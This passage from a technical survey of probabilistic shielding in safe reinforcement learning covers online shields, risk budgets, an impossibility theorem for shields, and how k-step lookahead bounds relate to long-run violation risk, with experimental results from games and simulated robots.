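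Short horizons also rest on the assumption, made in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), that an agent can avoid many violations by considering only the near future. For example, a vehicle three corridors away may turn off before it comes close. If it does not, the shield will detect it at a later check, while there is still time to react. The assumption fails where the last chance to avoid an accident comes more than k steps before it. The paper therefore advises choosing a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, and notes that the smallest adequate horizon depends on the setting.

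### Online shielding

The first probabilistic shields were lookup tables. A program analysed every decision state in advance and stored the results. Like the number of states, the computing time and the size of the table grow exponentially with the number of variables. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, proposed computing the shield during the run, and only for the decisions that the agent is about to face. The obstacle is time, because an agent in motion needs an answer by a deadline. Their solution uses the fact that many agents do not decide at every step. A robot in a warehouse, for example, chooses a direction only at crossings, and it can use the time it spends in a corridor to analyse the next choice. The method works as follows:

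1. The robot chooses a corridor and enters it. The computation for the next crossing starts immediately.
2. The shield builds a small MDP of the near future from the current positions of all vehicles. The robot's path to the crossing is already fixed, but the other vehicles move according to a probabilistic model of their behaviour, so several situations are possible when the robot arrives. From each of them, the MDP continues for k more rounds of moves, in which the robot can choose freely.
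3. For each corridor that leads out of the next crossing, a model checker computes the lowest probability of a collision if the robot takes it. This figure is an average over the possible situations on arrival, weighted by their probabilities.
4. The shield compares the corridors with the safest one, or with a fixed threshold, and blocks those that are too risky.
5. If another vehicle makes a choice while the robot is still on its way, the shield can repeat the calculation from the new positions. It can reuse many of the earlier values, and a corridor that had no risk before still has none.

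Each state in the small MDP includes the number of rounds played so far, so no state can occur twice in a run. One backward pass therefore gives exact values, with no need for a stopping rule.

Könighofer and colleagues name two conditions for using the method. First, the agent must be able to wait if the analysis is late, because they cannot bound the computing time. Second, decisions must be reasonably far apart. If the agent had to decide at every step, it would have almost no time for the analysis, and the MDP would become too large.

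### PAC-MAN and SNAKE

The early experiments used computer games, where accidents do no harm. In PAC-MAN, the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Jansen and colleagues first counted how often ghosts in small mazes made each move, depending on where the player was relative to them. They then used these frequencies as probabilities in larger mazes. The shield was a lookup table with a horizon of 10 steps. The learning agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for collecting them all, and it lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The results table gives averages over 300 training games.

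| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without → with shield | Win rate without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1 hour | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but in the largest one the agent never won a game. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from encircling the player. The way they calculated risk may also have contributed. To save time, they computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. This can underestimate the risk, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

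In a second experiment, the agent drove a forklift in a warehouse with other forklifts. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its training runs. It completed 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest, and 71% with a shield at eight crossings. Shielding more than eight made little difference, so a designer may need to analyse only a few dangerous places.

Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding on a two-player version of SNAKE. Each snake tries to eat five apples of its own colour before its opponent does, and a snake that crashes loses. The learning agent decides only at crossings, and the shield protects it from collisions with the other snake. They timed 200 shield computations for snakes of two lengths and horizons from 10 to 29. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation took less than a second. At 20, the average was below a second, but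 the slowest took about 3 seconds. At horizons close to 30, the average exceeded 10 seconds. The length of the snakes made little difference, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with it.

Online shielding avoids computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. This does not happen in a k-step check of a fixed model, but here the model itself expands as more situations come within reach. The worst-case time roughly tripled between horizons of 17 and 20 steps. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast could look only about six steps further ahead in the same time.

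With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent lost no training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. The first agent kept its shield during those 100 games, so the comparison does not show whether it had learned a better policy or the shield was simply still preventing collisions.

Könighofer and colleagues (2022) tested the two explanations with neural-network agents rewarded for winning by cutting off the other snake. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which penalized them 100 points for every blocked action. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield whose threshold was p = 0.01.

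| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, p = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, p = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, p = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, and none lost through a collision. When the shield was off, the agents trained with one did worse than the agent trained without one. They had seldom or never experienced a crash, and the penalties only partly made up for that. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it. The second explanation therefore fits better, at least for these agents.

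### Lookahead without a complete model

All these shields need an MDP of everything that matters for safety. The probabilistic logic shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) requires less. It combines uncertain sensor readings, such as an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, with logical rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". It then adjusts the agent's choices rather than blocking actions, multiplying the probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, which are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the shield changes the odds from 50:50 to 75:25.

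A compiler turns the rules into an arithmetic circuit. To look further ahead, the shield needs more sensors and a larger circuit. Yang and colleagues measured the effect in a version of Pac-Man, with violations on a normalised scale on which lower is better:

| Horizon | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
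| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | no result |

Adding a second step of lookahead reduced violations about twice as much as adding a third, and each of the two made evaluation roughly eight times slower. Adding a fourth made it about another forty times slower. A designer facing slowdowns like these has good reason to stop at two or three steps.

A simulator can also replace an explicit model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) used only the emulator that runs old Atari games. They wrote 43 safety properties, such as "do not overheat the gun", and tested seven trained agents. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for all agents.

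The shield runs the emulator forward from the current state, up to a fixed number of steps. It first tries the actions the agent prefers and explores alternatives only if those lead to a violation. It then picks the agent's favourite action among those that can start a safe path. If there is no safe path, the agent takes the action it would have taken without the shield, even if another action would be less dangerous. The games offer up to 18 actions at each step, so there can be almost 1.9 million possible sequences of five actions, but the shield usually finds a safe one early.

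With a horizon of five steps and no further training, the two shielded agents satisfied all the "shallow" properties, meaning those for which a safe way out always exists at most ten frames before the violation. This supports the premise that much danger is avoidable at short notice, but only for properties selected because they fit it. Of the 43 properties, 26 failed in every run for one agent and 21 for the other, both with and without the shield. In the game Bowling, the bad throw happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses all the pins.

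Later researchers have tried to check further ahead while avoiding the exponential growth in computation. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned simulator and estimates the danger beyond the simulator's horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends probabilistic logic shields from single actions to "options", courses of action that last several steps. Its system learns from one-step safety checks to estimate the probability that the agent will complete an option safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with step-by-step logic shields, and the agents performed the tasks equally well.

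## The case for bounding the risk of the whole run

A specification such as ℙ≤0.05 [F unsafe] limits the risk of an entire run, but a k-step shield starts a new calculation before every action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a compromise to limit computation. A shield without memory is tractable, but it leaves out the risk the agent has accumulated on the way to its current state.

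The omission matters in the example with four states in a row and a limit of 0.1, where the shield allows the risky action B every time. An agent that always chooses B over the harmless action A has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The second position is that a shield must track risk over the whole run to limit it.

### Risk budgets

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this accounting with a single number, the risk budget, which is the violation probability still allowed for the rest of the run. It starts at p.

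For each state s, the shield first needs an upper bound β(s) on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Interval iteration can compute these bounds. β is 1 in every unsafe state and must be at most p in the start state.

At each step, an agent in state s with budget y chooses an action, possibly at random. It also assigns a budget y′(s′) to every state s′ that it might enter next. Write Pr(s′) for the probability of entering s′ under the agent's choice. The shield accepts the choice on two conditions:

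- The expected next budget does not exceed the current one: Σ Pr(s′) · y′(s′) ≤ y.
- Every possible next state receives at least its minimum: y′(s′) ≥ β(s′).

When the agent arrives in one of these states, the budget it assigned to that state becomes the current one, and the others lapse.

In the example with four states, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it chooses B, it must assign a budget of 1 to the disaster, which has probability 0.1, so this uses the whole budget. If the disaster doesn't happen, the agent has no budget left and must choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it carries the 0.1 into the next state. The shield therefore allows B once, in whichever state the agent prefers. Könighofer and colleagues considered shields of this kind hard to compute. Here the agent proposes how to divide the budget, and the shield only has to check a weighted sum and the minimums.

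Könighofer and colleagues also objected that such a shield restricts the agent because of past risks that did no harm. But a limit on the run covers every way the run could have gone, including the one in which the first B ended in disaster. If the agent got its risk budget back each time a risk did no harm, the total risk would again be 0.34.

Budgets also allow an agent to take a large risk some of the time. With p = 0.05, an absolute shield that looks four steps ahead always blocks the robot's short route. A budget shield lets the robot take that route with probability 0.25. The robot can assign a budget of 0.2, four times p, to the first cell of the short route and 0 to the long route, which has no risk. The average budget across runs is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the limit still holds.

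*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the expected cost of a run may not exceed 0.5. The best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. A classical shield would rule out this policy by blocking the costly action altogether. A shield that capped the cost of each run at 0.5 would also rule it out, because one of the policy's possible runs exceeds that cap.

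### Why the total risk stays within p

Let rₙ(s, y) be the highest probability with which any agent, making only choices the shield accepts, can reach an unsafe state within n steps when it starts in state s with budget y. The claim is that rₙ(s, y) ≤ y for every n.

1. For n = 0, the probability is 1 in an unsafe state, where the budget must also be 1, and 0 in every other state.
2. Suppose the claim holds for n. To violate the specification within n + 1 steps, an agent in a safe state must enter some state s′ and then reach an unsafe state within n steps. The probability of this is at most Σ Pr(s′) · rₙ(s′, y′(s′)). By assumption, that is at most Σ Pr(s′) · y′(s′), which the first condition keeps at or below y.
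3. As n grows, the n-step probability approaches the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so this is also at most y. At the start, y is p.

The proof does not depend on what the agent is trying to do or how well it has learned, so the bound holds from the first training episode. The agent also always has an allowed action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require that one more round of the recursion not raise any value of β, which is the test optimistic value iteration applies to its guesses. The safest action, with budgets equal to β, therefore always meets both conditions, and the shield needs no fallback rule.

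If β is exact, the shield also lets the agent earn as much reward as the best policy with a total risk of at most p. An agent following any such policy can declare, for each possible next state, the probability that the policy will violate the specification from there. These probabilities average out to the policy's current risk, and none is below the minimum, so the shield accepts them and the agent can keep following the policy.

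The agent may lose some reward if β is inexact. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound this loss in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose β is too high by at most e in any state, β is g below p at the start, and the total reward of a run is always between −B and B. Then the loss is at most 2B · e/(e + g). For e = 0.001 and g = 0.04, this is about 5% of B.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents in six simulated environments with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the shield. The shielded agents stayed within the limit both during and after training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded agents, but the difference was larger in two tasks where the agent has to get past a field of lava. Unshielded PPO immediately learned to take the direct path, which was too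 risky, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the safe way across or around. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two established methods that add the limit to the learning objective, learned to respect it but did not achieve good rewards in any environment. When the researchers loosened the limit to 0.5, CPO found near-optimal policies in two simpler environments, though more slowly than the shielded agent. This suggests that tight limits caused much of CPO's difficulty.

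### An impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues consider shields that receive no declared budgets. Such a shield receives the history of the run, which consists of the states visited, the actions taken, and the probabilities with which the agent chose each action. It also receives the choice that the agent now proposes, and either accepts or replaces it. Ideally, the shield would have two properties:

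- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent's total risk is at most p.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy's total risk is already at most p, the shield never changes any of its choices.

For p = 0, the classical shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues proved that for every p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

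Suppose that p = 0.5 and that a robot's first move leads to an east room or a west room with equal probability. In each room it can take the stairs, which are safe, or jump, which always ends in an unsafe state. The policy "East" jumps only in the east room and "West" only in the west room, so each has a risk of 0.5 and is safe by the specification. The policy "Both" jumps in either room, so its risk is 1.

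Suppose that a shield has both properties and that the robot follows Both. The robot reaches the east room and proposes to jump.

- If the shield replaces this choice, it must do the same to a robot that follows East, since the history and the proposal are identical. But East is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
- If the shield accepts the jump, the east room alone contributes 0.5 to the total risk. To keep the total at 0.5, the shield must prevent the jump in the west room. There, the history and the proposal are the same as under West, so the shield also interferes with West, which is safe.

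In both cases the shield lacks one of the properties. The argument extends to other thresholds if we change the probabilities of the first move. For p = 0.05, the first move could lead to each room with probability 0.025, directly to an unsafe state with probability 0.025, and otherwise to a goal. The total risk is then 0.05 for jumping in one room and 0.075 for jumping in both.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend budgets to models with uncertain probabilities and call the resulting robust shield "sound and optimal", meaning that every policy it admits is safe and that it admits every safe policy. The theorem seems to contradict this claim, but the two results differ in the information the shield receives. A budget shield requires a budget for each room before the robot's first move, and the average of the two budgets may not exceed 0.5. Jumping with certainty requires a budget of 1.

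| Policy | Budget needed in the east room | Budget needed in the west room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| West | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shield accepts the first two declarations and rejects the third before the robot has entered either room. When the robot reaches the east room, its budget already distinguishes East from Both. A shield as Heck and colleagues define it cannot distinguish them, because the only evidence would be the robot's behavior in a room it did not enter.

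"Admits every safe policy" therefore means that each safe policy passes if it comes with the right declarations. But if a robot following East declares 0.5 for each room, the shield lets it jump in the east room with a probability of only 0.5. An agent that trains inside the shield can learn which declarations work best. A finished agent that outputs only actions makes no declarations, so someone would have to calculate its risk on every branch to supply them.

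### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

For agents that output only actions, Heck and colleagues propose two shields. Each has one of the strong properties and makes an assumption about the branches the run did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It keeps a tally called the incurred risk. At each step, it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of the history so far. It accepts choices as long as the tally is at most p minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

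The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It keeps a tally, the incurred safety, of how much the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk, with each reduction again weighted by the probability of the history. The shield permits risky choices only once this tally has reached the difference between the highest possible risk at the start and p.

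One can picture the worked example of Heck and colleagues as a corridor with three stretches. On each of the first two, the robot can either run, with a 0.1 probability of falling, or walk, with no risk of falling. On the third, it falls with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The limit on the probability of falling over the whole corridor is p = 0.2. This probability ranges from 0.1, if the robot walks the first two stretches, to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, if it runs them.

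Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run on the first stretch. If it runs now and walks later, its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If it walks both times, its risk is 0.1. The coin toss therefore raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to the average of the two, 0.145. The optimistic shield accepts the choice because this increase of 0.045 is within its allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

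The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Walking on the first stretch would lower the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081. The coin toss would achieve only half of this, 0.0405, so the shield makes the robot walk. The incurred safety is then 0.081, which meets the requirement, so the robot may run on the second stretch. Its total risk is 0.19.

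The optimistic shield can fail in this example. Suppose the robot always runs on the second stretch. If it ran on the first and did not fall, its history has probability 0.45, and running again adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 to the tally, for a total of 0.0855. If it walked on the first, its history has probability 0.5, and running adds 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Each branch's tally is below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. But the policy's total risk across both branches is the average of 0.271 and 0.19, which is about 0.23 and above the limit.

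The optimistic shield is therefore strongly permissive but only weakly safe, meaning that any single path it allows could also occur under some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it may block a choice whenever some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far, so it is only weakly permissive.

### Saturated shields and how to build them

In the two-room example, the pessimistic shield blocks both jumps, although allowing one of them would be safe. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and no safe shield allows all the same policies plus at least one more. A saturated shield might allow the jump only in the east room, or only in the west room. Another might allow it with a probability of up to 0.3 in one room and up to 0.7 in the other. Saturated shields exist for every MDP, and each allows at least as much as the pessimistic shield,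 but the proof that they exist does not give a general method for finding one.

Heck and colleagues instead approach a saturated shield step by step, using records of what an agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next record, which consists of a history and a proposed choice, and tentatively permit that choice after that history.
3. Calculate the highest total risk that any agent could reach with the permissions granted so far. Wherever there is no permission, the shield enforces the safest actions, so the calculation uses the lowest achievable risk there.
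4. Keep the new permission if this total is at most p. Otherwise, withdraw it.

The shield's decisions depend on the order of the records in the log. If a jump in the east room comes first, the shield permits it and can never permit a jump in the west room. Permitting a useless risk early can thus prevent the shield from permitting a worthwhile one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early records through another shield.

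The offline version builds the shield from an existing log. The online version starts without data and updates the shield after each episode, so it always blocks a new risky choice the first time. Updating the shield during the episode would allow the choice at once, but Heck and colleagues prove that this is unsafe. In the example with the two rooms, a shield that updated itself when the robot arrived would permit the jump in whichever room the robot had reached, since permitting the jump in only one room is safe. A robot that follows Both would then always be able to jump.

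### Experiments with finished agents

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks of different sizes, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. For each model, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. With three thresholds per model, this gave 36 combinations. In every model, at least one policy could avoid all risk.

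The comparison included an additive variant of the relative shield, which allows an action if it raises the risk by no more than a fixed margin. For five of the combinations, the table gives the total risk and the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed.

| Agent and limit | Risk with no shield | Safest actions only | Additive relative shield | Online construction | Offline construction |
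|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy, p = 0.01 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% | 0.010, 79% |
| Corridor, greedy, p = 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
| Small drone task, greedy, p = 0.05 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.049, 25% | 0.050, 26% |
| Large drone task, greedy, p = 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |
| Small drone task, random, p = 0.2 | 0.962 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% | 0, 72% |

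In the first row, the additive relative shield blocked nothing, and the risk remained almost 48 times the limit. With this shield, the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the last two rows, though, it kept the risk within the limit and allowed more than the constructed shields did. Its margin applies to single steps, so a designer has to check separately whether a given margin keeps a given agent within p.

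The constructed shields kept the risk within the limit, but they sometimes gave the agent little extra freedom. For the greedy power-management agent, the share of allowed choices rose by only 2 percentage points over a shield that enforced the safest actions. In the corridor, it rose from 2% to 20%.

The constructed shields also interfered with agents that needed no shield. The timid agent in the small drone task had a risk of 0.014 without a shield. With p = 0.05, the offline shield still blocked about 14% of the agent's choices and the online shield about 19%. The theorem rules out a general remedy for this, although a longer log can reduce the interference in a particular case.

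The pessimistic shield was about as permissive as the shield that enforced the safest actions. The optimistic shield often failed to enforce the limit. In the corridor, the random agent fell into the pit with a probability of about 0.73, with or without this shield. The shield failed because it weights each tally by the probability of the history. When an agent acts at random, each history soon becomes very improbable, so no single tally comes close to the allowance, even if the risks on all the branches add up to a large total.

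The better results required more computation and memory. On one processor core, the shield that enforced the safest actions handled between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, the offline shield between 1,600 and 2,300, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. The constructed shields added between 26 and 432 megabytes of memory, while the simpler ones added at most 14. Longer episodes slow the online shield down because it must process longer histories. In the small drone task, it handled 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes.

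A permission that applies only after one exact history is also of little use unless that history recurs. The offline shields in the table used a million recorded steps, although they allowed nearly as much after 40,000 in most cases with p = 0.2. Heck and colleagues therefore also built memoryless shields, which permit a choice in a state regardless of how the agent got there. In the power-management model, this reduced the additional memory from 391 to 27 megabytes. For the random agent with p = 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed every choice, while the offline shield allowed 84%. In the corridor with p = 0.1, however, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent only the safest actions.

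### Endless runs and uncertain models

When a robot patrols the wet floor forever, β is 1 in every state, so a budget shield also needs a time limit, and the state has to include the number of steps left. For a 20-step patrol with p = 0.07, a budget shield would allow a hasty first step, which brings the total risk to 0.068. The robot would then have to be careful on almost every remaining step.

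Both kinds of shield also rely on a correct model of everything that affects safety. Suppose the weak floor on the robot's short route gives way with probability 0.3, but the model uses 0.2. A robot that takes this route a quarter of the time then has a risk of 0.075, even though the budget shield enforced a limit of 0.05 at every step. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the assumption of a known model strong, but note that most shielding methods share it.

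*ProSh* keeps the budget but does not use the model. It replaces β with an estimate of the lowest achievable future cost, which the agent learns from experience. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected cost during training, but the bound depends on the accuracy of this estimate. Their proof that the method preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

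## Whether short-horizon bounds limit long-run risk

A budget shield needs a bound on the lowest achievable risk of the whole run from every state, but some models are too large to compute this bound. A k-step check is often still feasible, and its users hope that keeping the risk small over each short stretch will keep it small over a run of N steps. How far this holds depends on whose behaviour the check describes and on whether the agent always has an acceptable action left.

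### Checking the policy the agent follows

Suppose that the designers know the agent's policy. They divide the run into windows of k steps and find that, from every safe state in which a window can start, the policy has a probability of at most e of a violation within that window. The agent then survives the first window with probability at least 1 − e. If it does, it starts the second window in a safe state and again survives with probability at least 1 − e, so it survives both with probability at least (1 − e)². There are N/k windows, rounded up, which gives

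total risk ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^(N/k)

With N = 100, k = 10 and e = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%.

The bound is exact when every window has the same risk. A robot that patrols the wet floor and always steps carefully falls with probability 0.001 per step. Its ten-step risk is about 1%, within a limit of 5%, but its 100-step risk is 9.5%. To guarantee a total of at most 5% over ten windows, the designers would need to set e to about 0.005.

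### Checking only that a safe continuation exists

The lookahead shields described earlier do not know the agent's policy. They allow an action if some continuation after it keeps the k-step risk within p. A violation on the next step also counts as a violation within k steps, so the next step has a risk of at most p. But the agent does not have to follow the continuation that passed the check. In the next state the shield looks for a new one, and the agent may take a risk of p again. If every state it reaches offers an acceptable action, it survives each step with probability at least 1 − p, and

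total risk ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

For N = 100 and p = 0.05, this is 99.4%, which is hardly a guarantee. The table compares the two bounds for k = 10 and e = p = 0.05.

| Length of run | If the check covers the policy followed | If the check covers only the safest continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| 20 steps | 9.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 steps | 22.6% | 92.3% |
| 100 steps | 40.1% | 99.4% |

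Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) prove the weaker bound in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* and point out that it does not depend on k. They also show that no better bound holds in general. Their example has one safe state with a harmless action and an action that leads to disaster with probability p. The shield allows the risky action however far it looks ahead, because the harmless one will still be available afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action every time reaches the bound exactly. In an example by Heck and colleagues, two actions that each pass a local check together exceed a limit of 0.1.

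A designer could make p small enough for even the weaker bound to be useful. To bound the total risk at 5% over 100 steps, p would have to be about 0.0005, and on the wet floor even a careful step would exceed that limit. The relative shield does not provide even the weaker bound, because it sets no fixed limit on risk.

### Dead ends

Neither bound holds if the agent can reach a state with no acceptable action. An example is the robot with the long safe route and the short risky one, when k = 3 and p = 0.05. A three-step check misses the possible fall on the fourth step, so the shield allows the short route. In the first cell of that route, the robot's only action has a risk of 0.2. This exceeds p, so the shield cannot allow the action, but its fallback rule makes the robot take it.

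The total risk is 20%, more than either formula would give for a run of four steps. The formula for a known policy would give 9.8% with e = 0.05, and the formula for the safest continuation would give 18.5%. If the floor always gave way, the robot would be certain to fall, but the check at the start would still find no risk. So no formula that contains only p, k and N can limit the total risk.

The danger in this example is deferred: it comes more than k steps after the last decision that could have avoided it.

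Scarbro and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Their theorem requires that the initial state have an acceptable action and that an agent under the shield never reach a "stuck" state, which is not yet unsafe but has no acceptable action. They also construct an MDP in which the probability of getting stuck approaches 1, even though the shield allowed every action the agent took. A longer lookahead or a different threshold would prevent this in that MDP, but there is no general limit on how often a shielded agent gets stuck.

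### An experiment with the horizon

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments that varied k from 6 to 200 in five simulated environments. The shield estimated the transition probabilities from data while the agent learned. The researchers ran each setting 100 times with a threshold of 0.05, then used the model checker PRISM to calculate how likely each final policy was to produce an unsafe episode.

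In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Later checkpoints are more dangerous, and the agent can leave early through an exit. In "crossroads", it chooses one of two roads at the start and stays on it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. In "aircraft", it must keep its distance from a plane that changes altitude at random, and episodes end after 20 steps. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

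| Horizon k | Gravity | Crossroads | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61, 47.1% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.50, 8.2% |
| 25 | 22.16, 21.5% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 50 | 19.36, 13.2% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 75 | 13.55, 6.9% | 9.57, 40.1% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 100 | 8.27, 4.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 200 | 1.24, 1.5% | 5.12, 0.0% | 14.89, 8.3% |

In gravity, an agent without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, and even the shortest horizon reduced that share. But the share of unsafe episodes did not fall below 5% until k reached 100, and each longer horizon reduced the reward. At k = 200, the agent was unsafe in 1.5% of episodes and earned almost no reward.

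In crossroads, an agent with a shield horizon of up to 75 steps took the risky road and had the same reward and risk as an agent without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. (The 40.1% matches the earlier bound only by coincidence.) The paper does not give the probability of slipping at each step, so the results do not show how the danger is spread along the road.

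The horizon hardly mattered in the aircraft environment, where anything beyond 20 steps is redundant. Even when the check covered the whole episode, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, above the 5% threshold. According to the researchers, the shield mostly used its fallback rule, so the threshold rarely affected which actions the agent could take. In the remaining two environments, the unsafe share stayed between 3.1% and 4.9% at every horizon, with no clear trend.

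### How often agents get stuck

Agents that infer their state from sensors get stuck more easily. Scarbro and colleagues designed a shield for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The shield uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of states containing the true one with a chosen probability, provided that the calibration data resemble the situations the agent will meet. It allows an action only if the action would be acceptable in every state in the set. Raising the chosen probability enlarges the sets, so the shield allows fewer actions. Their theorem about N steps does not cover this shield, because the theorem assumes that the agent always knows its state.

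Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prove a bound for uncertain perception in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. An interval POMDP is a model with hidden states in which the probability of each sensor reading lies within an interval, here estimated from labelled data. The bound contains two probabilities:

- β is the lowest probability, given the readings so far, that an allowed action is acceptable in the true state.
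- γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system within a designated set of safe states.

Each step is therefore safe with probability at least βγ, and a run of N steps is safe with probability at least (βγ)^N. Both bounds hold with a chosen confidence over the random training data. The run bound has the same form as the bound for a shield that checks only the safest continuation, with 1 − βγ in place of p, and it shrinks just as fast. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the strictest threshold Scarbro and Mangal tested, the run bound is 36% over 20 steps and 0.6% over 100. They acknowledge that the guarantee can become vacuous even when measured safety remains high.

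They simulated 200 runs for each setting and counted each run as failed, stuck or safe. The table shows some of the results for runs where the sensor probabilities were drawn at random from within the intervals. The conformal shield used a different perception dataset from the other shields in the table, so its rows are not directly comparable with theirs.

| Task and shield | Setting chosen for | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
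|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, interval POMDP | Fewest failures | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle avoidance, interval POMDP | Fewest failures | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacle avoidance, single estimate of each probability | Fewest failures | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Taxiing, conformal | Fewest failures | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Taxiing, conformal | Most safe runs | about 75% | few or none | 25% |

In obstacle avoidance, the interval shield had a failure rate of 6%, compared with 16% for the shield that used single estimates, but it also more than halved the share of runs that finished safely. Its failure rate is low partly because it stops the agent, so that rate alone can make the shield look better than it is. A guarantee that assumes the agent never gets stuck is of little use for such a system.

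### What restores a long-run bound

A k-step check ignores everything after step k. Designers can correct this by adding a condition on where the k steps end.

One option is to require that continuations end in a state from which the agent can stay safe. Let C be a set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever without a violation. Suppose the check finds a continuation that, with probability at least 1 − p, avoids danger for k steps and ends in C. The agent can then follow this continuation and afterwards the policy that keeps it in C, with a total risk of at most p. For the robot, C contains the start, the long route and the goal, but none of the three cells on the short route. After k = 3 steps on the short route, the robot is in the third cell, so this route fails the new check, although it passed the old one.

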